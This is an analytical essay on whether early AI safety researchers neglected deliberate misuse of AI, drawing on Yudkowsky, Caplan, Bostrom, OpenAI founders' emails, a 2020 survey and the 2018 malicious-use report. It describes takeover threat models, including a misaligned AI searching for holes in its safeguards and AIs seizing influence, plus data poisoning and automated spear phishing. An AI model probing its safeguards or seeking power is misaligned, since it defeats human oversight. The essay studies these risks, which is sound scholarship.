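Yampolskiy's most useful contribution to the charge that misuse was overlooked may be a test for safety work. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) says that a safety mechanism not designed to resist attacks by malevolent people "cannot be considered a functional safety mechanism", and presents this as an implication of Yampolskiy's earlier paper with Pistono.

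Suppose engineers solve the control problem and build an AI that faithfully pursues the goal they give it. If a hacker flips the sign of that goal, the AI will pursue the reversed goal just as faithfully. On this view, protection against misuse is part of what makes an AI safe, and engineers who leave it until after they have solved control may have to redesign the system.

The test concerns only what a mechanism's designers tried to do. If it required success, nothing would pass, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also claimed that every security system eventually fails. They thought this was tolerable for ordinary software, where people may lose money, privacy or at worst their lives in a breach, but there is a chance to do better next time. They argued that a single failure with a superintelligence could be final.

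"Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: A Timeline of AI Failures" lists sixteen failures of AI systems between 1959 and 2016, including software that labelled black people as gorillas and a robot that killed a man at a car plant. The list excludes failures due to hacking or other intentional causes, so it can't show how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do.

The control-first writers also thought about enemies, but they meant the AI. In a statement that Caplan published the same year, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that aligning a superhuman AI is hard "above all" for the reasons that cryptography is hard. He warned that if anything goes wrong, a powerful mind may start searching for holes in the safety measures. He wanted designers to assume that their safeguards were broken and invite others to prove it.

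A safeguard that could survive this kind of search would probably stop most hackers too, but it would do less to stop people who already have access. An AI's owner, or a programmer allowed to change its goals, can misuse it without defeating any safeguard, unless its designers also planned for bad owners. Yudkowsky briefly proposed one such plan, a separate body of overseers.

### Caplan and the un-nice governments

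Yudkowsky wrote that statement because Caplan had asked people who feared one disaster in particular to explain why it kept them awake when others didn't. In his answer, Yudkowsky also complained that people were already talking about misuse and ignoring control, which is almost the reverse of the charge against him. He compared the people trying to build AGI to engineers building a bridge to a pot of gold. There was "some noise", he wrote, about keeping the bridge and the gold in the correct hands, but none about how strong the steel had to be.

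Caplan thought that AIs not being automatically nice was a weak reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously "un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, but only because many governments would make un-nice AIs on purpose.

So Caplan saw the danger in misuse, which critics think the early field overlooked, but he didn't ask for more attention to it. His complaint was that Yudkowsky overrated misalignment. He said that un-nice AIs were no scarier than the un-nice governments that already existed. He even thought that AI might make nuclear war a little less likely, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics.

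Caplan also rejected the idea that an AI might improve very quickly, and his argument depends heavily on this. If AI stays at roughly human strength, an un-nice government with AI is still a government that others can deter. If AI gives a government an advantage that nobody can counter, the comparison with existing governments fails, and his premise that governments will build harmful AI on purpose becomes a reason for alarm.

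In the comments, Yudkowsky asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a much smarter AI with a pointless goal like making paperclips would not be dangerous, that AIs would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build such an AI except a government that meant to. Yudkowsky did not dispute that a government might build one deliberately. Another reader pointed out that Caplan had already agreed that an AI could harm people without hating them, because they were in its way. If so, a dangerous AI would be easy to make by accident, even without a malevolent government.

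In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether "nonaligned AI" would end the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. The bet doesn't cover misuse, so Caplan would still win if a dictator used perfectly obedient AI to enslave half the planet.

He later told Vox that AI was "no more scary than the human beings behind it". He said that AI in North Korean hands would be scary in the way that long-range missiles are. He also compared AI to domesticated animals, which serve their owners' interests. He was assuming that the owners can control AI, which Yudkowsky denied.

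### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen (2025), who was outside the early groups, made a more recent version of the charge in *ASI existential risk*. He argued that discussions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) focus too much on whether it will escape control, and that the basic danger is the power it would provide, whether humans or machines used it. He was mainly criticizing people now working on alignment, though he traced their arguments largely to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others outside the companies.

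Nielsen illustrated this with a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design a virus and help release it. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan, recruited more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and made chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, and according to a historian Nielsen quotes, the police found enough sarin to kill over four million. Aum mostly failed for lack of skill, and Nielsen fears that ASI would supply that skill.

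Nielsen thought the emphasis on rogue AI had done harm in two ways. Some people find a machine takeover implausible and conclude that AI poses no existential risk. Others accept the risk and go to work on alignment, which makes AI systems better products and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped to start a race towards artificial superintelligence.

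When people told Nielsen he was worried about "misuse, not agentic ASI", he replied that he was "emphatically" not saying that. He argued that if ASI makes it cheap to kill most of humanity, civilisation is in trouble whether or not anyone controls the ASI. He did not claim that rogue AI was unlikely.

A defender of the control-first argument can reasonably say that an aligned superintelligence could refuse to invent such weapons, and might protect people from them better than any human institution, so solving control would go a long way towards solving misuse. Nielsen replied that this works only if one organisation with an aligned superintelligence becomes totally dominant. Otherwise, he argued, armies, spy agencies and criminals will have AIs of their own, with different restrictions or none. He also thought unrestricted systems would always be easier to build, because people can agree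 on what it means to understand nature but not on which knowledge an AI should withhold.

The disagreement therefore turns on the control-first premise that the first superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage.

Nielsen took seriously the objection that institutions will cope, as they have with most new technologies, by screening orders for viral DNA and by ordinary police work. He expected this to work for a while, but worried that ASI might increase destructive power faster than institutions can adapt. He admitted that he had no full plan for avoiding this.

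### What the picture leaves out

These criticisms suggest how the early writers could have missed misuse without deciding to ignore it. If a scenario involves only one AI and its builder, it leaves out ordinary attackers who use a system somebody else made. Weak systems matter in it only as steps towards the strong one. And because nobody can defend against a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, defences such as police officers, spam filters and rival AIs have no role.

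Suppose N people try to do harm with some existing AI, each succeeds with probability s, and each success does damage d. The expected damage is N × s × d. Uplift raises s, and it may also raise N, because more people will attempt a crime once it becomes easier. Defenders lower s. The formula does not include p, the chance that a builder can control a superintelligence, so someone could study p for fifteen years without learning about misuse such as phishing.

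One reply is Alexander's point that the abuses he considered are tiny beside human extinction. This reply is strong for fraud, since even a great many frauds wouldn't end the world. It is weaker if a small group could start a pandemic with a system well short of superintelligence, because a single misuse could then do enormous damage.

Some writers, including Alexander, also considered a world with many AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a slow takeoff could produce competing AGIs, and that those least constrained by respect for human values might win. But the danger they described came from the AIs, not from their owners. A reader of Caplan's blog objected to the "monolithic" picture of one evil machine and suggested that a society of AIs might have its own Interpol to catch dangerous members. Another reader replied that humans have no Interpol for squirrels, implying that an AI police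 force might protect only other AIs.

It is harder to establish whether this picture caused the neglect. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people had historically paid less attention to malicious uses of AI, but that would also have happened if a small field had left crime to criminologists.

Pistono and Yampolskiy set out to write about malicious people and named eleven kinds, but within a few pages they were describing a lone, hidden superintelligence and a defenceless human race. This is what one would expect if expecting superintelligence shapes what people notice even when they are looking for something else. However, Yampolskiy expected superintelligence just as much when he wrote his taxonomy only months earlier, and he included ordinary people such as a tax cheat and a janitor.

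## The case that the field never dismissed misuse

The most dismissive remarks about misuse are Yudkowsky's on al-Qaeda and Alexander's on Dr. Evil, and neither spoke for the whole field. Yampolskiy had called malevolent design the field's most important problem a month before Alexander's essay, and OpenAI, the laboratory Alexander was criticising, had just told the press that it wanted to protect the world from misuse.

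Defenders of the early field can cite many more examples, most from 2015 or later. But a writer can mention a danger in one paragraph and never return to it, so it matters how thoroughly each one discussed misuse.

### OpenAI's answer to Dr. Evil

Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before he co-founded OpenAI. In two blog posts called *Machine Intelligence*, Altman (2015) wrote that superhuman machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, mainly because a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. But he expected the first serious dangers to come from humans and such machines working together, and so expected misuse to cause trouble before loss of control did. He wanted governments to prepare for accidents and for malevolent people using a machine to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. He thanked several people for reading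 drafts, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Altman's remedies were mostly for accidents, though. He suggested that developers keep advanced systems on computers with no network connection, have a human approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. He wasn't optimistic that these measures would stop anything except honest mistakes, because humans would always be the weak link. His main proposal against malevolent people was for regulators to monitor for groups that seemed to have help from a powerful machine. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman machine must not harm humanity, which would cover misuse too, but admitted nobody knew how to implement it.

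By May 2015 Altman was discussing a new laboratory with Elon Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints their messages. Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. In June he proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

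When Levy asked in December whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered, in a passage Slate Star Codex quotes at length, that most humans are good and can contain the bad ones together, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than everything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In March 2016 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted much the same answer for a magazine, but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

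This is a theory of how to prevent misuse. It assumes that most people mean well, that their AIs are about as strong as the attacker's, and that defending is about as easy as attacking. It also assumes that the AIs obey their owners, the assumption Alexander attacked.

The founders' fear of concentrated power eventually extended to Musk. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and former Google researcher, wrote to Musk for himself and Brockman. He said the company structure then under discussion could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's goal, he wrote, was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and he reminded Musk that they both feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. Sutskever was worried about human takeover, and he didn't treat that worry as premature.

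But he also admitted that he and Brockman had been careless. Expecting success had seemed presumptuous, so they had not seriously considered what it would mean and had been willing to ignore the question of who would control an AGI. They had helped start a laboratory to keep power widely distributed, and almost two years later they were only beginning to ask whether their own plans would do that. A few months later, Brockman summarized the control-first argument to Musk: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

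These emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders thought but weaker evidence of what the early safety field thought. Altman admired Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he was an investor, and most of his colleagues were machine-learning researchers. The emails also stayed private for years, so nobody at FHI or MIRI could have built on them.

### The unscrupulous builder

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

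Sutskever took the essay to be about a fast takeoff in which a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. He wrote that in that case, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enormous computing power to build a dangerous AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company did not need to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

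While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted the lines about becoming less open but left the sentence about the unscrupulous builder out of the main text of its post.

The harm in that sentence comes from an unsafe AI that takes off quickly, not from someone misusing a safe one. The builder skips the hard work of safety, so he is Alexander's Dr. Amoral. He could also be malicious, but Sutskever's argument doesn't need him to be. The e-mail is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's founders accepted the control-first argument than that they feared misuse. Secrecy, the remedy that Sutskever and Musk agreed on, would hinder both malicious builders and careless ones, so OpenAI's later caution about publishing does not show which kind it was worried about.

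### Bostrom's two paramount problems

In a 2016 FHI technical report, published in a journal the following year, Bostrom judged openness in AI by its effect on two problems he called "paramount". One was the control problem, and the other was the political problem of ensuring that the people or institutions empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good. A human takeover would be a failure to solve the political problem.

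He thought openness would make the control problem worse. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race to build a superintelligence becomes closer, and the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the AI is ready, or makes the AI run a hundred times slower, a developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slowdown, but one with rivals close behind would lose its place to somebody less careful. He expected that with enough competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

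On the political problem, he quoted Musk's remark to Levy and agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he also considered a world of many independent powers in which attack was easier than defence. His example was an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. He thought that somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or because they wanted the world to end, and that the chance of avoiding this would fall as more people had the technology.

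The risk rises quickly with the number of people who have the technology, as a small calculation (not Bostrom's) shows. If each of n people has an independent probability q of releasing the organism, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent with ten people, about 37 per cent with a hundred, and less than 1 per cent with five hundred. Altman's good majority doesn't help here, because its members can't undo what one bad person has done.

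Bostrom doubted that openness would reliably prevent a takeover. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing the algorithms favours those who already have money and influence. If progress depends on one last clever idea, sharing everything else lets a small group, or a "guy in a garage", add that idea and take control of the future.

After weighing all this, he judged that, from the standpoint of existential risk, a closer race would probably worsen both the control problem and the political problem. He had counted the danger of monopoly in favour of openness, so he could have reached the opposite conclusion. This was a proper examination of misuse, at least for misuse of very advanced AI. He gave less space to weaker systems. He noted that governments might use robots to break up protests, and that machines able to track submarines could undermine nuclear deterrence, but he left these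 matters to public debate and policy makers.

A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on large-scale risks, described the AI safety community as divided over openness. Many people feared that one company would control AGI and choose its values, while many others feared that open-sourcing AGI would lead to misuse. Both groups were worried about what people would do with AI. In January 2017 Bostrom gave a talk titled *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*.

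### A paragraph or a programme

A programme of work, unlike a mention, has funding, several people pursuing related questions, and later work that builds on earlier work. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the research on AI risk, so its treatment of misuse is a good place to look for such a programme.

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early account by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists "intentional misuse" alongside catastrophic accidents, with AI as a weapon and as a tool of social control as examples. It suggests that a philanthropist could fund technical research to make advanced systems robust, predictable and aligned with the right goals, though such research would do little to stop an owner who wants to use a system as a weapon. It also suggests research in law, ethics, economics and policy, which could cover misuse but isn't specifically about it.

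In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for that year. *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong* quotes his view that misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI "any more than for any other powerful technology", though he did think it worth asking some questions about. Unlike many remarks from this period, his gives a reason specific to misuse, but that reason holds only as long as AI helps malicious people in roughly the way that other powerful technologies do.

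Open Philanthropy later listed misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects as risks that could each cause a global catastrophe. But the technical research it offered to support was aimed at reducing accidents. Anyone who wanted to study misuse would have had to apply under strategy and policy.

The technical agendas of the time show the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, were mostly about making AI reliable, but they also raised the ethics of autonomous weapons and predicted that attackers would use machine learning in cyber attacks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Amodei as its first author, was about accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from poorly designed systems. That definition excludes misuse, and the paper mentions abuse of AI only among related topics. Russell's *Human Compatible*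 (2019) has a chapter on the misuses of AI, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the book is about control and came out a year after the malicious-use report.

The campaign against autonomous weapons came closest to sustained work on deliberate harm. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, which Bostrom cited for the fear that such weapons would start arms races and give terrorists and assassins new tools. So the institute that published the research priorities also campaigned publicly against one kind of misuse. But autonomous weapons are only a small part of misuse, and a campaign to ban them does little about fraud or hacking.

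*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes the public debate as clustered around two poles, unemployment and a superintelligence obsessed with paperclips. This left a gap between mild and extreme risks.

### What researchers believed in 2020

Some researchers may have taken misuse more seriously than their publications suggest. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at organisations such as MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how probable various causes were.

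Three of the causes involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The other two were war between humans that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI by one or more actors outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

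The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named causes and 20 per cent for other scenarios, so the typical respondent thought misuse about as likely a cause as the single hostile superintelligence. The mean estimates for the named causes were higher, between 15 and 18 per cent each. The means for war and misuse add up to at least 30 per cent for catastrophes that people bring about on purpose. Misalignment was still the larger worry, with a median of 50 per cent for its three kinds together.

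Respondents disagreed a great deal, which these figures do not show. For every cause, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random.

The survey is still the best evidence that AI safety researchers did not, as a group, dismiss misuse. But it came more than two years after the malicious-use report, so it can't establish what anyone thought in 2010. Its closest evidence about earlier opinions is that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes two earlier surveys, by Müller and Bostrom in 2012–2014 and by Grace and colleagues in 2016–2017, but the results it reports are for AI catastrophes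 in general, so they don't show what researchers thought about misuse in particular.

The question also covered only existential catastrophes, so the answers don't measure how seriously people took fraud or repression. A person can think misuse is likely without thinking they should work on it. When a reader tried to derive research priorities from the results, Clarke replied that the respondents were too uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that no field corresponds to just one scenario. Better cooperation between countries, for example, would probably make both war and misalignment less likely.

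One of Clarke and colleagues' conclusions helps the critics. They noted that the hostile superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it no more likely. They could refer respondents to a book by Bostrom for a fuller account of that scenario, but for misuse they referred them to a 2016 piece by Karnofsky.

### Why so little was published

People who thought about misuse may have kept quiet to avoid giving attackers ideas. Researchers call the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. OpenAI's founders thought in these terms. Altman wanted dangerous releases to require board approval, and Brockman told the magazine that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

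But Altman and Brockman were talking about releasing AI itself. Describing how people might abuse it is much less risky, and the writers who did so were not secretive. Altman published his examples of financial markets and air traffic control on his blog. Bostrom described his microorganism in an openly available journal article, without any biology that a terrorist could use. He said he had been brief because the paper was preliminary, and many points it covered in a few words could each have filled a separate analysis.

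Fear of information hazards may well explain why nobody published detailed plans for an attack. It is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of general analysis, such as who might attack, how much AI would help them and what defenders should do first. It is also hard to test, because a field that is silent out of prudence looks the same from outside as one that hasn't thought of the problem. Pistono and Yampolskiy did at least say that they were withholding details.

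The early groups may also have left misuse to people who already worked on deliberate harm. Biologists were publicly debating experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, computer security researchers studied hackers, and arms-control specialists studied weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) lists biosecurity and advanced AI as separate focus areas, so the same funder was supporting work on deliberate and natural epidemics separately from its AI work. Karnofsky chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and a funder using those criteria could reasonably prefer misalignment, which hardly anyone else was working on.

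This explanation is more plausible than secrecy, but it works only if somebody in those other fields was studying what AI would change. Estimating uplift requires both a biosecurity expert's knowledge of how difficult it is to make a pathogen and an AI researcher's knowledge of what the next systems might be able to do. If each group assumes that the other is responsible for misuse of AI, nobody makes the estimate. None of the works that named misuse in 2015 and 2016 assigned this question to anyone in particular. Bostrom came closest when he advised policy makers to keep watch.

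### Where the charge survives

The record shows that early AI safety work did not ignore misuse or reject it on principle. Bostrom made it one of his two main problems, Open Philanthropy named it as a risk in print, and OpenAI began with a theory of how to contain it. But these examples are stronger evidence for some periods and kinds of misuse than for others.

Nearly all the texts that defenders cite date from 2015 or later. Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost every scenario except the hostile superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, meaning since about 2017. For the decade before 2015, defenders have much less to cite, such as Yudkowsky's worry about a programmer called Dennis who wants to own the world, Bostrom's warning about the operator of an oracle, and one paragraph in a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy. These show that people knew about misuse,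 but none of them explains in detail how it would happen or how to prevent it.

The later examples are also mostly about power. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Bostrom worried about who would hold an AI strong enough to dominate the world or design a plague. They wrote much less about the misuse that was likely to arrive first, such as a criminal using an ordinary system, and did little more than list examples of it. Altman's air traffic control example takes up part of one sentence, and Bostrom covers cyber attacks in a single sentence.

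## The 2018 malicious-use report and its forecasts

The first long treatment of ordinary misuse by people from the early AI safety groups began at a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge chaired it. On the first day, specialists in computer security, AI and robotics gave talks focused on underexplored risks, and participants then discussed attacks and defences in groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft, sent it to all the participants and to outside experts, and published the final version a year after the workshop. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged partial funding from the Future of Life Institute.

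### Who wrote it

Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, announced the report on the institute's website as the work of 26 authors from 14 institutions. Seventeen of them had ties to AI safety. Seven were affiliated with FHI, including Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, and four came from CSER. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Michael Page worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner at Open Philanthropy. The other two were university researchers who had written on AI safety: Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who had worked with Amodei on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Yampolskiy, who had argued that the field neglected malicious design. The remaining nine authors included two employees of the security firm Endgame, two researchers from the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), and specialists in law, political conflict and digital rights.

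The malicious-use report was mostly the work of AI safety people. But its authors are listed in order of contribution, and Yampolskiy and Amodei come last, so their names are weaker evidence of their interests than they look. Most of the field's longtime researchers were not authors. Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of FHI attended the workshop, and Bostrom is only thanked for comments or conversations. Nobody from MIRI is among the authors or the 36 listed participants.

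### Properties, threats and domains

Brundage and colleagues began with six properties of AI that matter for security.

1. It is dual-use. The same software can find security holes for a defender or an attacker, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives.
2. It is efficient and scalable. Once a facial recognition system works, its owner can run it on thousands of cameras for much less than the cost of hiring people to watch them.
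3. It can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go.
4. It can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.
5. It spreads quickly. Researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.
6. It has new weaknesses of its own. An attacker can corrupt the data an AI learns from, exploit a badly designed goal, or change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

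*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted three changes from these properties. Existing threats would grow, because more people could carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. New threats would appear, such as swarms of drones too large for people to steer. The typical attack would also become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems.

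The report then looked for these changes in three domains: digital security (attacks on computers and their users), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure), and political security (surveillance, propaganda and deception). For each, it described the existing balance between attackers and defenders, how AI might alter it, and who could intervene, such as drone manufacturers or email providers.

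*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four modest recommendations. It called for policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and for AI researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on and to warn the people affected when they foresee a harmful use. It also recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, where firms hire "red teams" to attack their own systems, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. Most of its other advice took the form of questions for further research, on the grounds that it was too early for specific proposals that might not work.

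### Spear phishing, worked through

Spear phishing works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour, since the attacker must choose a target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. Attackers therefore have to choose between scale and effectiveness.

As an invented example, suppose a criminal has 100 hours. He could send a million identical messages that fool one recipient in 100,000, or write 100 tailored ones that fool one in ten. Either way he gets ten victims. If software wrote a million tailored messages that fooled only one recipient in a hundred, he would get 10,000.

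Automation also changes who gets attacked. An attack is profitable when the chance of success times the expected takings exceeds the cost of the message. If a criminal spends an hour worth $50 on a careful message that works one time in ten, he needs victims who will yield more than $500. If an automated message costs five cents and works one time in a hundred, he needs only more than $5. It therefore becomes profitable to attack people whom no skilled fraudster would have bothered with, including people whose language the criminal doesn't speak.

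Brundage and colleagues had some evidence that attacks using AI were coming. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a system that wrote tweets based on a user's interests and got a high rate of clicks on a link that could have been malicious. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, probably with a lot of human labour. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent expected such an attack within a year.

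Their forecast that attacks would grow was also conditional on nobody building adequate defences. They knew that defences can scale up too, since a large email provider can protect hundreds of millions of people by improving one spam filter. But they thought it would probably prove much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from hacking, since even security experts fall for spear phishing.

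### A different question

Brundage and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet analysed the combination of AI and malicious intent comprehensively, but they knew of partial work. A congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report had all raised the threat, and there were separate literatures on drones, autonomous weapons, social media bots and terrorism. One of the 26 authors, Gregory Allen, had recently co-written a report on AI and US national security that covered similar topics.

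*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that work on the social implications of AI had paid more attention to unintended harm, such as algorithmic bias, than to deliberate misuse. It did not accuse AI safety researchers of dismissing anything. It treated AI safety as a neighbouring area and cited papers from MIRI and OpenAI as examples. Its references omit both of Yampolskiy's papers on malevolent AI, although he was a co-author of the report. However, its conclusion warns of powerful systems to which anyone can add their own goals, and says that the damage may depend on "whose bidding such systems are doing". Pistono and Yampolskiy had written almost the same words two years earlier.

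Brundage and colleagues asked who would gain from AI that mostly does what its user wants, whereas the control-first writers had asked whether it matters who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. They considered only systems that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass humans at every task within fifty years, but they placed the consequences outside their main scope and discussed them in one paragraph of the conclusion, citing Bostrom.

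A person could accept Yudkowsky's answer to one of these questions and Brundage's answer to the other. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not say whether misuse or misalignment was worse, but it did claim that AI would probably play a central part in many security problems well before it could outperform people at everything. If so, the control-first argument gives no guidance for the years before that point, even if it is sound about what happens at the end of them. Anyone who used it to set aside all misuse needed to believe that those years would be few or fairly harmless.

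The 2018 report also left out the kind of misuse that had most worried Bostrom and the founders of OpenAI. Some people at the workshop thought that the concentration of power in a few organisations was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues mentioned this opinion in an appendix, but excluded such concentration because they considered it a threat from the whole system rather than a direct malicious use. Earlier writers had considered a small group that seizes the world with a superintelligence. Neither they nor the 2018 authors, who considered criminals with phishing programs, gave much thought to a person who kills a very large number of people with the help of an AI far short of superintelligence.

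### Biology and the largest harms

That in-between case usually involves biology, which is not one of the three domains. Brundage and colleagues often mentioned biology in the 2018 report, but only as an example of how to govern something dangerous, and they never asked whether AI might help somebody make a pathogen. They described the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms and promoted a moratorium on certain experiments. They recommended the debate over research that makes organisms more dangerous, in order to understand the threat, as a model of healthy discussion about what to publish. They also noted that biologists restrict very few publications.

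The workshop included someone with biorisk expertise, Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2017 paper on planning chemical syntheses with neural networks, but does not discuss how such a tool might help a poisoner. The five-year limit probably partly explains this omission, because in early 2018 no AI system could hold a competent conversation about laboratory work. Later sections cover how well AI systems can now do so and how laboratories responded.

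The report did discuss the largest harms, in a passage on who would get good defences. It argued that the organisations with the most to lose, such as governments and big companies, would adopt new defences first, while individuals, small firms and poor countries would get them later, if at all. The "most massive category of harm", such as an attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, was therefore also the least likely. The report added that the risk would depend on whether attacks or defences developed faster.

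This argument is reasonable for a missile base, where one wealthy owner can pay to guard the place where the harm would start, but it doesn't apply to an epidemic. A person who makes a pathogen in a rented laboratory doesn't need to break into anything, and the victims are the badly defended members of the public whom the report had just described. So if AI could help somebody make the weapon instead of stealing it, one of the largest harms would fall on the people with the weakest defences. Bostrom had seen part of this in 2016 with his example of an engineered microorganism, though he wasn't thinking of AI in the next five years.

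### How the scenarios turned out

Brundage and colleagues illustrated their domains with short scenarios, several of them written as fiction. They warned that these were not definitive forecasts, that some might not be technically possible within five years (by February 2023), and that others were already happening in a limited form. They gave no probabilities, so the scenarios can't be scored the way probabilistic forecasts can. Readers can still look for the closest real event to each scenario and examine what role AI played in it.

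| Scenario in 2018 | Closest real event | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Police software flags a man as a threat after he rants online and buys smoke bombs | Human Rights Watch reported in the same month that police in Xinjiang, in western China, had a system that flagged people for investigation using mass-collected data | Right, and already true |
| Realistic fake video or audio of a leader | A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender (2022); phone calls to American voters in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice (2024) | Right, though people quickly recognised the Zelensky video as a fake |
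| Fraudsters imitate a victim's real contacts, perhaps eventually in a video chat | An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues (2024) | Right, about a year after the five years ended |
| A criminal gang uses AI to find software flaws and holds the data on millions of devices to ransom | Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign (2025) | Partly right, but late, and the attackers were spies with about thirty targets |
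| A cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and explodes | Drones carrying explosives flew towards President Maduro at a parade in Caracas (2018) | A similar attack, but people steered the drones |
| Self-aiming rifles give unskilled people a sniper's ability | A remote-controlled machine gun, reportedly with AI to correct its aim, killed an Iranian nuclear scientist (2020) | Similar technology, but in the hands of a state |

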